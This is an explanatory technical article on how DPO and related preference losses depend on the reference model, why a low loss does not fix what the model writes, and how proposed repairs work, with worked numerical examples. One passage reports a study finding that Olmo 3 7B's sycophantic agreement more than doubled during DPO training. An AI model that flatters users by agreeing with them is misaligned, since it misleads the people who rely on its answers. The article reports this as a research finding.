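# How DPO-style preference losses fail when the reference model changes

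## The DPO loss and the reference model it is measured against

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example contains a prompt and two responses, and a human rater or, more often now, a strong language model has judged which response is better. Training raises the likelihood of the better (chosen) response relative to the worse (rejected) one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the usual way to fit a chatbot to people's preferences. DPO needs no separate reward model and generates no text during training.

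DPO needs a second language model, the reference, usually a frozen copy of the model at the start of training. The loss compares each response's likelihood under the model in training with its likelihood under the reference. Several of DPO's known failures result from this comparison. The loss can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely, and a different reference gives a different training signal for the same pair of responses.

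### Responses and their probabilities

A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, computing a probability for each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response y gives the probability of the whole response given the prompt x, written π(y|x). The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over all possible responses.

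The product of many token probabilities is tiny, so people usually work with logarithms. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. A value of −40 corresponds to a probability of about 4 in a billion billion, which is normal for a sentence or two because there are so many possible sentences. Differences between log-probabilities correspond to ratios between probabilities. If a response's log-probability drops by 5, the response has become e⁵, or about 148, times less likely.

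### From a reward to a loss on pairs

RLHF in its classic form starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates good answers. The SFT model then generates pairs of responses, human raters compare them, and a reward model learns to give each response a score r(x,y) that agrees with the comparisons. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to

maximise: average of r(x,y) − β · KL(π ‖ ref)

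In this objective, ref is the reference model, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(y|x)/ref(y|x)] over responses that the policy generates. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as the policy moves away from the reference. The coefficient β (beta) sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on, and an unconstrained policy tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

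DPO starts from the fact that this problem has an exact solution. Move the KL term inside the average and divide by −β, and the task becomes to minimise the average of

log[ π(y|x) / (ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)) ]

If the denominator were a probability distribution, this average would itself be a KL divergence, and its minimum would lie where the policy equals the denominator. The denominator does not sum to one over all responses. Dividing it by its own sum, Z(x), repairs that, and since Z(x) does not depend on the policy, the position of the minimum stays the same. The best policy is therefore

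π⋆(y|x) = ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy starts from the reference model's probabilities and reweights them by reward. If two responses' rewards differ by 0.2 and β is 0.1, the optimum multiplies the reference model's odds in favour of the better response by e², or about 7.4. If β is 1, the factor is only about 1.2. In both cases, the optimum still depends on the reference model.

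Nobody can use this formula directly, since Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could possibly give. The next step turns the formula round and solves it for the reward:

r(x,y) = β · log[π⋆(y|x)/ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

The first term on the right, the implicit reward, is β times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability of a response and the reference model's. The second term is still impractical to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only by such a term predict the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy, so dropping the term changes neither.

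It drops out of its own accord once preferences enter. The usual model of a rater's choice, due to Bradley and Terry, gives the probability that y⁺ (chosen) beats y⁻ (rejected) as σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic or sigmoid function. Both responses answer the same prompt, both rewards contain the same β · log Z(x), and the subtraction cancels it. What remains is the margin, the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one:

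m = β · log[π(y⁺|x)/ref(y⁺|x)] − β · log[π(y⁻|x)/ref(y⁻|x)]

The DPO loss for the pair is −log σ(m), the usual loss for a classifier that predicts which response the rater preferred. Training minimises the average of this loss over the dataset. The loss depends on four log-probabilities, two from each model, but only through the margin m.

The derivation guarantees that the DPO loss and the RLHF objective have the same optimal policy if the Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences perfectly. It does not determine the path that gradient descent takes on a finite set of pairs, with a network in which changing one response's probability also changes the probabilities of others.

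### What one training step does

The gradient shows the route more directly. For a single pair it is

∇loss = −β · σ(−m) · [ ∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x) ]

Each gradient descent step on the DPO loss raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected response. Both effects are scaled by the same weight, σ(−m), where m is the pair's margin. When the policy is still identical to the reference, every margin is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. The weight falls below 0.05 at a margin of 3 and below 0.01 at a margin of 5, where the pair contributes almost nothing to the gradient. At a margin of −3, where the policy favors the rejected response more than the reference does, the weight is 0.95.

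This weight matters. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a version without it, which raises the probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones with constant strength, and found that it can make the model degenerate. On a task of summarising forum posts, the model trained without the weight produced summaries that were mostly the word "when" repeated.

The reference model does not appear in the bracketed term of the gradient. As Lambert explains in *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF and post-training, the reference is frozen, so its log-probabilities vanish on differentiation. They remain only in the sigmoid weight, so the reference affects only how strongly each pair contributes to the gradient and when that contribution fades. The weight depends on how much the policy has widened the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities relative to the reference, not on whether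 the policy ranks the responses correctly.

Beta also acts through the weight. To reach a margin of 3 with β at 0.1, the policy needs a gap of 30 between the two log-ratios. With β at 0.5 a gap of 6 is enough, so the weight fades earlier and the policy stays closer to the reference. Lambert contrasts this with online reinforcement learning, which applies the KL penalty to each new batch of samples and in some runs adjusts its strength during training. In DPO the dataset and β fix the final distance from the reference in advance, at least if training runs to the optimum.

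Published values of β are sometimes on different scales. The standard loss sums log-probabilities over all tokens in a response. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a variant for Olmo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, that divides each response's log-ratio by its length before applying a β of 5. This is equivalent to a β of 0.1 in the standard loss for 50-token responses, and 0.01 for 500-token responses. So a β of 5 in the length-normalized loss may well keep the model less close to the reference than a β of 0.1 in the standard loss.

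### One pair in numbers

Suppose that β is 0.1, the default in the original DPO experiments, and that a pair stands as follows after some training.

| | Reference log-probability | Policy log-probability | Log-ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | −40 | −45 | −5 | −0.5 |
| Rejected response | −42 | −60 | −18 | −1.8 |

The margin is −0.5 − (−1.8) = 1.3. At the start, when the policy and reference were identical, the margin was zero and the loss was −log 0.5, or 0.693. The loss is now −log σ(1.3), about 0.241. As a classifier of which response is preferred, the policy has gone from 50 to 79 per cent confidence in the right answer. The weight on the pair has dropped from 0.5 to 0.21.

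This is good progress by the measure that training uses, but both implicit rewards are negative. The chosen response is about 148 times less likely than it was, and the loss has fallen only because the rejected response is roughly 66 million times less likely. The formula allows this because it doesn't fix the absolute probabilities.

### A finite target

The logistic loss also keeps falling as the margin grows, though ever more slowly, so the best margin for any single pair is infinite. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows how this weakens the tie to the reference. If raters always prefer y⁺ to y⁻, the Bradley–Terry model can express that probability of 1 only through an infinite difference in reward. With an infinite difference, the formula for the best policy gives the rejected response probability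 zero whatever the value of β. The KL term, which ties the policy to the reference, becomes weaker as preferences become more one-sided.

Preference data often look unanimous, even though real preferences rarely are. If 80 per cent of people prefer an answer, three or four raters could easily all choose it, and a pair with only one label always looks unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that classic RLHF suffers less from this because reward models in practice underfit. They never get near the infinite rewards needed to fit such data, which keeps the policy near the reference. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this accidental protection. Stopping training early helps, but someone has to decide when to stop.

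Their own remedy is identity preference optimisation (IPO). The RLHF objective in effect rewards the policy for the log-odds that a rater prefers its responses, a quantity without an upper limit. IPO rewards the preference probability itself, which cannot exceed 1. After a derivation parallel to DPO's, the loss for a pair becomes

(h − 1/(2β))²

where h is the margin divided by β, that is, the plain difference between the two log-ratios. *A General Theoretical Paradigm* and *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) both write τ where this formula has β. The factor of one half comes from counting each pair in both orders. In the order (chosen, rejected) the target for h is 1/β, in the reverse order it is 0, and the sum of the two squared distances is smallest midway.

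In the worked example, the gap h is −5 − (−18) = 13, and with β at 0.1 the target is 5. The IPO loss started at 25, would have been zero at a gap of 5, and is now 64. DPO would keep widening the gap, while IPO would narrow it by raising the probability of the rejected response and lowering that of the chosen response further, since its gradient contains the same bracket with the sign reversed. IPO's finite target limits the gap between the two responses but doesn't prevent the chosen response from becoming less likely.

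The target also depends on the reference model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) rewrites the IPO loss to show that a perfectly trained policy's log-ratio between the two responses equals the reference's log-ratio plus a constant. In the example, the reference favours the chosen response by 2, so the trained policy would favour it by 7. If the reference had favoured the rejected response by 6, the rejected response would still be more likely under the trained policy, even at a loss of exactly zero.

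### How a reference can change

In the standard set-up, the reference stays fixed throughout training. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) observes that alignment practice almost always anchors to the initial SFT model, whereas classical PPO (proximal policy optimisation, the reinforcement-learning algorithm behind much of RLHF) typically measured its steps from the previous version of the policy. Fixing the reference also saves memory. The DPO runs in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* compute the reference log-probabilities once, before the first update, and then no longer need a second model. Lambert, in the chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms* of his RLHF textbook, says this halves peak memory.

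The reference can, however, be a different model from the one the policy starts as. The original DPO paper allows for this. It uses the model that generated the preference data as the reference where possible, and otherwise trains a stand-in on the chosen responses to reduce the mismatch. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* says that other work has hardly considered which model should be the reference. If the policy and the reference start as different models, margins need not start at zero, and some pairs start with almost no weight while others start close to full weight.

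The reference model can also change when training happens in several rounds. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) applies DPO to one preference objective after another, and each stage uses its own starting model as the reference, so the second stage is measured against the model the first stage produced. The study presents this as matching practical pipelines. For evaluation, it uses the original base model as the reference instead, which puts the margins from different stages on the same scale.

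The reference can also move while training is under way. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) proposes two schemes under the name Trust Region DPO. The "hard update" copies the policy into the reference after a fixed number of steps, and each copy returns the margins to zero and the sigmoid weights to one half. The "soft update" shifts the reference part of the way towards the policy at every step, as a moving average of parameters:

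new reference = α · policy + (1 − α) · old reference

where α, a weight between 0 and 1, sets how far each step moves the reference. Either scheme gives up the convenience of log-probabilities computed once and for all, because the cached values go stale as soon as the reference changes.

Some variants of DPO don't use a reference model. SimPO, one of the variants Lambert lists, uses the average log-probability per token as its reward and sets a fixed target margin between the rewards of the two responses.

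### DPO in 2025 and 2026

DPO took some months to catch on. Lambert recalls that people first had to find the right data and settings, including surprisingly low learning rates. In October 2023, Zephyr-β became the first popular model trained with DPO, and Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3, and Nemotron 4 340B followed.

More recent open recipes tend to use DPO as one stage among several. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the successor to Olmo 2, describes one of the best documented. It reports that further training the model to imitate reasoning traces from Qwen3 32B, a larger open model, made it worse. The same traces helped when they were used as chosen responses, each paired with a much poorer rejected response. This approach is based on delta learning, the idea that the gap in quality between the two responses matters more than the quality of either.

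*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes two parts of the Olmo 3 preference data. One has 125,000 pairs, with chosen responses from Qwen3-32B and rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B. The other has 125,000 pairs drawn from a pool of 23 open models, with GPT-4.1 picking the chosen and rejected responses. Other models wrote both responses in the first set, whereas in the original DPO recipe the reference model generated the pairs. The same study found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during DPO and stayed high through the next stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

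*Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a family of open multimodal models, places DPO after reinforcement learning rather than before it, as the fourth of five stages. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes an online form of DPO, in which the current policy generates candidate responses during training and a reward model grades them. Its developers weighted both sides of each pair by the reward model's confidence, so that a 55 per cent preference counts as a weak one, and stopped training early when their evaluation scores levelled off. Lambert also lists SmolLM 3, Nemotron 3 and LFM2 among the models from 2025 that used DPO or a closely related method.

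He also wonders why DPO comes up so rarely at frontier labs. He guesses that it works well in recipes like Olmo's, where the training data comes from many different teacher models, and that most labs have the engineering staff to use methods that can produce better models. He describes DPO as a path to a solid model, "but not to the best model". This is one well-placed practitioner's judgement, since the largest labs publish little about how they train.

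## Why a low loss does not fix what the model writes

A policy can have a low DPO loss and write almost nothing but nonsense. The argument for this rests on three premises, none of which is about neural networks:

1. The loss for a pair depends on the policy only through the difference between the two responses' log-ratios.
2. A given difference is a single equation with two unknown probabilities.
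3. Responses outside the dataset appear in no term of the loss.

A policy can put most of its probability on text that no rater has judged and still reach as low a loss as a policy that writes the chosen answers. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, illustrate this by multiplying the probabilities of both responses by the same number. The number cancels in the margin, so the loss does not change.

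### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses: a chosen one, a rejected one, and a string of gibberish that is not in the dataset. Let β be 0.1.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Gibberish | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.693 |
| Sensible policy | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.491 |
| Broken policy | 0.01 | 0.000001 | about 0.99 | 0.336 |

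The broken policy writes gibberish 99 per cent of the time but has a lower loss than the sensible policy. It makes the chosen response 50 times less likely than the reference does and the rejected response 490,000 times less likely, and the loss depends only on the ratio of these two factors. The sensible policy could reach a lower loss, 0.225, by also cutting the rejected response's probability to one in a million. The broken policy could then match that loss by making the rejected response another 99 times less likely.

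Accuracy on preference pairs does not distinguish the two policies either, because both have a positive margin and therefore rank the pair correctly. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) warns that such accuracy does not show that a model generates better responses.

The KL term in the RLHF objective also covers the gibberish, so it would differ between the two policies. It is 0.62 for the sensible policy and 4.51 for the broken one. Asadi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *C2-DPO*, show that the DPO loss can also be derived from a different problem, in which the KL term covers only the responses in the dataset. The optimal policy for that problem tends to lower the probability of both chosen and rejected responses.

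This is consistent with the original derivation, which in effect assumed that the comparisons cover every response. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has a unique optimum when the sampling distribution gives every possible response some probability. In the example, adding a second pair in which a rater prefers the chosen response to the gibberish reverses the ranking of the two policies. The average loss over both pairs is 0.575 for the sensible policy and 0.771 for the broken one. A few comparisons can cover the example's three responses, but a language model can give so many responses that no dataset comes close to covering them all.

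### No target for the gap, and none for the level

The best margin for a pair with a single label is infinite (see the previous section), but more labels can make it finite. If four out of five raters prefer the first response, the average loss over their votes is lowest where σ(m) equals 0.8, at a margin of 1.39.

Even then, the level of either probability remains open. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, an earlier version of the C2-DPO paper, show why by treating DPO as a classification problem. They replace the hard label (the chosen response wins with certainty) with a soft one (it wins with probability 1 − ε). The loss is then lowest when

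π(y⁺|x) = η · π(y⁻|x), with η = ((1 − ε)/ε)^(1/β) · ref(y⁺|x)/ref(y⁻|x)

This is the equation of a straight line through the origin, and every policy on the line has the same loss. In the paper's example, the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.02 and the rejected one 0.01, β is 1 and ε is 1/11, so η is 20. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 satisfy the equation, and both are higher than under the reference. Probabilities of 0.001 and 0.00005 also satisfy it, and both are lower. (The paper prints 0.0002 instead of 0.00005, which must be a slip because it would make the ratio 5.) The line continues down to the origin, where both probabilities are zero.

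IPO belongs to the same family, and in this classification view its fixed target corresponds to a soft label of σ(1/2), or about 62 per cent confidence in the chosen response. Jiang and colleagues observe that the probability of each response can still drift from its reference value under this target. With β at 0.1, the IPO loss is practically zero for a policy that gives the chosen, rejected and third responses probabilities of 0.9835, 0.0065 and 0.01. The loss is also practically zero for a policy that gives them 0.01, 0.000066 and 0.99.

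### Global optima that write unseen text

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, prove a general version of the three-response example. They assume that no response occurs in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for every response. Under these assumptions, a policy is a global minimum of the DPO loss exactly when it gives every rejected response zero probability and every chosen response a nonzero probability. The probabilities of the chosen responses can be arbitrarily small, and the rest can go to responses that never occur in the data.

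Fisch and colleagues point out that a larger β can slow the optimiser's progress towards a degenerate solution but cannot stop it from getting there. They acknowledge that their assumptions are simple, but think they are closer to practice than they look, since real datasets have only one or a few labels per pair and real policies have billions of parameters. They describe the outcome as an odd kind of overfitting. An overfitted model usually reproduces its training examples too closely, but this one may almost never write anything like the preferred ones.

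### Does training end up there?

The argument so far is about which policies have a low loss, but gradient descent reaches very few of them. Training starts at the reference model and normally stops long before the margins become huge, and each update to the network's shared parameters changes many responses at once. A defender of DPO could reasonably argue that these facts keep real training away from the broken policies.

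Starting at the reference protects the model in the three-response example. If each response has its own logit, the raw score that softmax converts into a probability, a gradient step on the DPO loss raises the chosen response's logit, lowers the rejected response's by the same amount, and leaves the gibberish's unchanged. When the loss has fallen to 0.336, the value for the broken policy, the chosen response has a probability of 0.9997 and the gibberish 0.0002. Training from the reference also moves probability away from unseen text in the setting of the theorem by Fisch and colleagues, where degenerate optima exist but gradient descent does not reach them.

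However, a language model builds all its responses from the same tokens with the same parameters. Fisch and colleagues study a very simple model with this property, a bag of words, in which each word has one score regardless of its position or neighbours. Suppose the vocabulary is "the", "cat", "sat" and "ran", all equally likely at first. The chosen response is "the cat sat" and the rejected one is "the cat ran". Both responses contain "the" and "cat", so the gradients for those words cancel. Training raises the score of "sat", lowers that of "ran", and leaves the other two unchanged.

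| Scores of "sat" and "ran" | "the cat sat" | "sat sat sat" | DPO loss (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.693 |
| 1 and −1 | 0.021 | 0.15 | 0.598 |
| 3 and −3 | 0.0019 | 0.75 | 0.437 |

The chosen response's probability rises a little and then mostly disappears, while the loss falls throughout. Fisch and colleagues prove that, in a bag-of-words model like this one, an upper bound on the chosen response's probability never rises during training. They also prove that responses consisting only of the word that most distinguishes chosen from rejected become more probable relative to the chosen response. A transformer, unlike a bag-of-words model, can learn to raise the probability of "sat" only after "the cat". The example therefore shows that gradient descent can lead from the reference model to a degenerate policy when responses share parameters, but not that this will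 happen in a real network.

Early stopping offers only partial protection. In the bag-of-words model, the chosen response deteriorates fastest when it is varied and differs from the rejected one in only a few words. Fisch and colleagues infer that stopping early enough to protect these pairs means underfitting pairs whose responses have little in common. Asadi and colleagues add that early stopping works much like a soft label, so there is still only one equation for the policy's two probabilities.

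There is also reason to expect both responses in a pair to become less likely during training. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, note that after supervised fine-tuning both are far more likely than meaningless text. As the weights change, the model tends to lose some of what made them likely, and once the gap between the two is wide enough, the loss does not push it to recover. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) tracked the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses and found that it declined gradually under DPO but held steady under a modified loss called BDPO. The paper attributes the decline to the form of the loss as well as the use of fixed data.

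The three-response example exaggerates how much probability the dataset's responses hold. Its chosen and rejected responses start with 99 per cent of the probability, whereas a real response may have a log-probability of −40. Any language model, good or bad, mostly writes text outside the dataset. A fall from −40 to −45 does little harm if other good answers to the prompt become more likely, but a lot if they become less likely too. In experiments by Asadi and colleagues, raising the chosen response's probability did not always give the best model, and the best results usually came when some unseen answers also became more likely. The loss does not determine which unseen answers gain probability, so that depends on how the network generalises. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) likewise notes that two policies can make the same progress on the objective while redistributing probability in very different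 ways.

### Repairs that add a constraint

Fisch and colleagues start with the missing target for the gap. They train a reward model on the preference data and then fit the policy to its scores, minimising

[ (r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)) − (r̂(x,y₁) − r̂(x,y₂)) ]²

where r is the reward model's score and r̂ the policy's implicit reward. Every pair now has a finite target, and the target reflects how much better one response is, which IPO's constant does not. The loss still contains only differences, though. The proof that this "distillation" recovers the RLHF optimum requires data that cover every possible pair of responses.

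To anchor the level, Fisch and colleagues add a penalty on KL(ref ‖ π). This swaps the arguments of the usual KL divergence, so the average is over responses sampled from the reference. The divergence becomes very large when the policy gives almost no probability to responses that are likely under the reference. In the three-response example, it is 1.57 for the sensible policy and 8.33 for the broken one. They call methods with this penalty pessimistic because adding it amounts to preparing for the worst of several plausible reward models.

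Their main experiment trained PaLM 2 XS, a small Google model, to summarise forum posts. An "oracle" reward model relabelled the data and later judged the results. The training sets of 30,000 pairs varied in length bias, with the longer summary winning in 20 to 80 per cent of pairs. Where the longer summary won in half the pairs or fewer, every distillation method beat both DPO and IPO. On a dialogue dataset without such a bias, the gain was small. The best variant, which distils from five reward models, won 65.8 per cent of comparisons with the SFT model, against 64.2 per cent for DPO. Ordinary DPO with only the KL penalty added showed no advantage over the distillation methods. These results support the finite target more than the anchor, and because the experiment tested robustness to biased labels, they provide little evidence about probability leaking into unseen text.

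Asadi and colleagues supply the missing second equation directly. In one version of their method, the chosen and rejected responses must have the same total probability as under the reference. In the three-response example, this keeps the gibberish's probability at 0.01, which rules out the broken policy. The rule is strict for real responses. With reference log-probabilities of −40 and −42, as in the previous section's worked pair, the chosen response can become at most 14 per cent more likely.

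Their other version requires the two log-ratios to add up to zero, so the chosen response's log-probability rises as much as the rejected one's falls. Combined with a finite target for the gap, either rule guarantees that the chosen response gains probability and the rejected one loses it. In training they use a softer form, which adds a penalty of λ times the squared deviation to the DPO loss. The worked pair's log-ratios of −5 and −18 add up to −23, so with their λ of 0.0002 the penalty is 0.106, on top of a DPO loss of 0.241.

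In their tests on Zephyr-7B-SFT, the logarithmic version scored higher than DPO and three other methods designed to prevent the same collapse. The benchmark was MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions with answers graded by GPT-4. It also beat DPO on a 13-billion-parameter Olmo model. On summarisation with the older GPT-J, the advantage appeared at higher sampling temperatures, where the model's output is more random.

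Proximalized preference optimisation (PRO), the method of Guo and colleagues, brings unseen responses back into the loss. They show that DPO's loss, averaged over all possible pairs, has the same gradient as

−β · average of s(y) · log π(y|x) + ½ · average of KL(½ ‖ σ(r̂(x,y₁) − r̂(x,y₂)))

where s(y) is the probability that y beats another randomly drawn response, minus one half. The first term raises responses that usually win and lowers those that usually lose. The KL term compares a coin toss with the policy's implied preference between two responses, and penalises any difference in their implicit rewards. It needs no preference labels, so it can include responses that nobody has rated. Standard DPO computes both terms on the labelled pairs alone, and Guo and colleagues trace the undetermined likelihoods to this shortcut.

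Since no one can sum over all responses, PRO groups the unseen ones into a single "hyper response", whose probability is 1 minus the total probability of the labelled responses. One version of the method is equivalent to DPO with extra comparisons in which every labelled response ties with the hyper response. In the three-response example, the gibberish is the hyper response. If all three comparisons count equally, the total loss is 1.90 for the sensible policy and 2.16 for the broken one.

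In a real model, the hyper response has nearly all the probability from the start, so its implicit reward stays close to zero, and the ties pull each labelled response back towards its reference level. The ties do not control how probability moves within the hyper response. Guo and colleagues accept this limitation, arguing that most unseen responses start out so unlikely that they will remain rare even after moderate gains. That is plausible for any single response, but there are so many that their gains could add up to a large share of the probability.

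In tests on Pythia-6.9B with a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, DPO with β at 0.1 produced responses that grew much longer during training and won fewer comparisons with the dataset's preferred answers. Both measures stayed steady under PRO. In another experiment, Mistral-7B was trained with a range of β values for each method, and the best results were compared. The pairwise version of PRO scored 20.2 on the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 test of chat quality, against 18.4 for DPO, and 29.0 on IFEval, a test of instruction following, against 19.2 for DPO. DPO was slightly ahead on the ARC science questions, at 61.8 against 61.3.

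In a harder test, Guo and colleagues discarded 99 per cent of the responses labelled good and trained the model with a version of PRO for single responses labelled good or bad. The model produced strings of repeated, meaningless tokens and won only 5.6 per cent of comparisons. Raising β tenfold and then a hundredfold did not help. When they instead raised α, the weight on the KL term, from 2.5 to 17.5, the win rate rose to 57.2 per cent, above the 53.4 per cent they had reached with the full dataset. This agrees with what Fisch and colleagues say about β, although the loss here was PRO's, not DPO's.

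*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) addresses the problem earlier in the derivation, by replacing the KL divergence in the RLHF objective with other measures of distance between distributions. It examines which of these keep the optimization tractable without driving the probabilities of both responses towards zero.

### Averaging over the current model's samples

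In a short blog post, *Fixing DPO but I have a dinner reservation …*, Cho objects to the use of a fixed dataset. He argues that minimising the loss on stored pairs gives no reason for the trained model to prefer the good responses in those pairs to an arbitrary sequence. He would instead average the DPO loss over pairs drawn from the current model, because those are the responses users will get.

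The policy then affects the average loss in two ways, by changing the loss on each pair and by changing which pairs come up. The gradient therefore has two parts (the signs in the post are wrong, but correcting them doesn't change the idea). One is the ordinary DPO gradient. The other multiplies a pair's loss by the gradient of both responses' log-probabilities, which moves the model away from pairs with a high loss and towards pairs with a low one. If the model writes gibberish, the gibberish will soon appear in a pair with another response, so it now affects the loss.

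In the three-response example, if raters prefer both other responses to gibberish, Cho's average is 0.689 for the sensible policy and 0.703 for the broken one. The sensible policy correctly gets the lower average, but the difference is small because each policy usually draws the same response twice, and such a pair has a margin of zero regardless of the response's content.

The proposal is also expensive because someone has to judge each new pair. In Cho's example, chemists would need to synthesise two molecules before they could tell which is better. Importance sampling would let stored pairs be reused by weighting each according to how likely the current model is to produce it compared with the reference. These weights become erratic as the model moves away from the reference, so Cho recommends drawing fresh pairs as often as the budget allows, though he reports no experiments.

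## Where the probability goes when rejected text is pushed down

The probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so when training makes the rejected response less likely, some other response must become more likely. Often the chosen response loses probability too, and the gain goes to text that no rater compared. Two mechanisms can cause this. First, the model may represent the chosen and rejected responses so similarly that lowering the probability of one also lowers the other's. Second, the softmax function, which converts the model's scores into probabilities, shifts probability towards the most likely output whenever training pushes down an output that is already unlikely. The two mechanisms need different fixes, and preference data that avoids one can cause the other.

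### Chosen and rejected responses that resemble each other

Let g⁺ be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability with respect to the model's parameters, and g⁻ the same for the rejected response. A DPO step moves the parameters in the direction g⁺ − g⁻. For a small step, this changes the chosen response's log-probability by

step size × weight × (‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻)

The product g⁺·g⁻ measures how much raising the probability of one response also raises that of the other. If the responses have little in common, the product is near zero and the chosen response becomes more likely. If the product exceeds ‖g⁺‖², pushing the rejected response down lowers the chosen response's probability more than the direct push up raises it, and both responses become less likely. Earlier fine-tuning on the chosen responses can make this condition easier to meet, since g⁺ is small when the model already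 predicts most of their tokens.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) coined the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the average log-probability of chosen responses while the preference loss improves. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are substantially worse. Earlier work had blamed small models, large datasets, long responses or the supervised stage before DPO. To test whether any of these was necessary, Razin and colleagues trained models on a single prompt with one-token answers.

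The model had to answer whether it agreed with the statement in each prompt. After one round of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, DPO trained the model to prefer one token to another. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preference | Chosen token's probability | Tokens that gained |
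|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" with a leading space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

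The fall in Llama's probability for the preferred token, from 0.99 to 0.03, may well be harmless even though it looks the most alarming, because the tokens that gained notable probability all mean "yes". The shift is more troubling when the preferred and rejected tokens have similar meanings. For example, a model trained to prefer "No" to "Never" can end up answering "Yes". The same happened without the supervised stage, and with IPO in place of DPO.

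A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the hidden embedding h, a vector the network computes from the text so far, and the token's unembedding vector W. For a single pair of tokens, the DPO gradient moves h in the direction W(chosen) − W(rejected). Any component the two unembeddings share cancels, so h moves only in the direction in which they differ.

An invented example with two dimensions shows how this can favour the opposite answer. The first number in each vector stands for negative meaning and the second for plainness. "No" is (1, 1), "Never" is (1.5, 0) and "Yes" is (−1, 1). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves h in the direction of their difference, (−0.5, 1), which makes h plainer but also less negative. Moving h by this difference adds 0.5 to the score of "No" and 1.5 to that of "Yes", and subtracts 0.75 from that of "Never".

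| Units moved | No (chosen) | Never (rejected) | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.007 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.001 | 0.54 |

The odds of "No" against "Never" grow from 8.5 to about 360, so the loss falls at every step, but by the end "Yes" is the most likely answer. In a real model, training also changes the token vectors, not just h, and the change to the token vectors favours the chosen token. Whether the chosen token gains or loses probability depends on which effect is larger.

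For responses of more than one token, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity, the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

CHES = H⁺·H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

H⁺ is the sum of the hidden embeddings that the model computes along the chosen response, and H⁻ is the same sum for the rejected one. The formula matches the condition for a single step with the sign reversed, so a high score predicts a fall in the chosen response's probability. If H⁺ is (3, 1), a rejected response with H⁻ at (3, 0) gives a score of −1, while one with H⁻ at (0, 3) gives −7. Doubling the length of the first rejected response moves H⁻ to (6, 0) and raises the score to 8. Length has a similar effect in real models. Over 99 per cent of the dot products in the formula were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, so the highest-scoring pairs often had long rejected responses. A second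 version of the score corrects for length.

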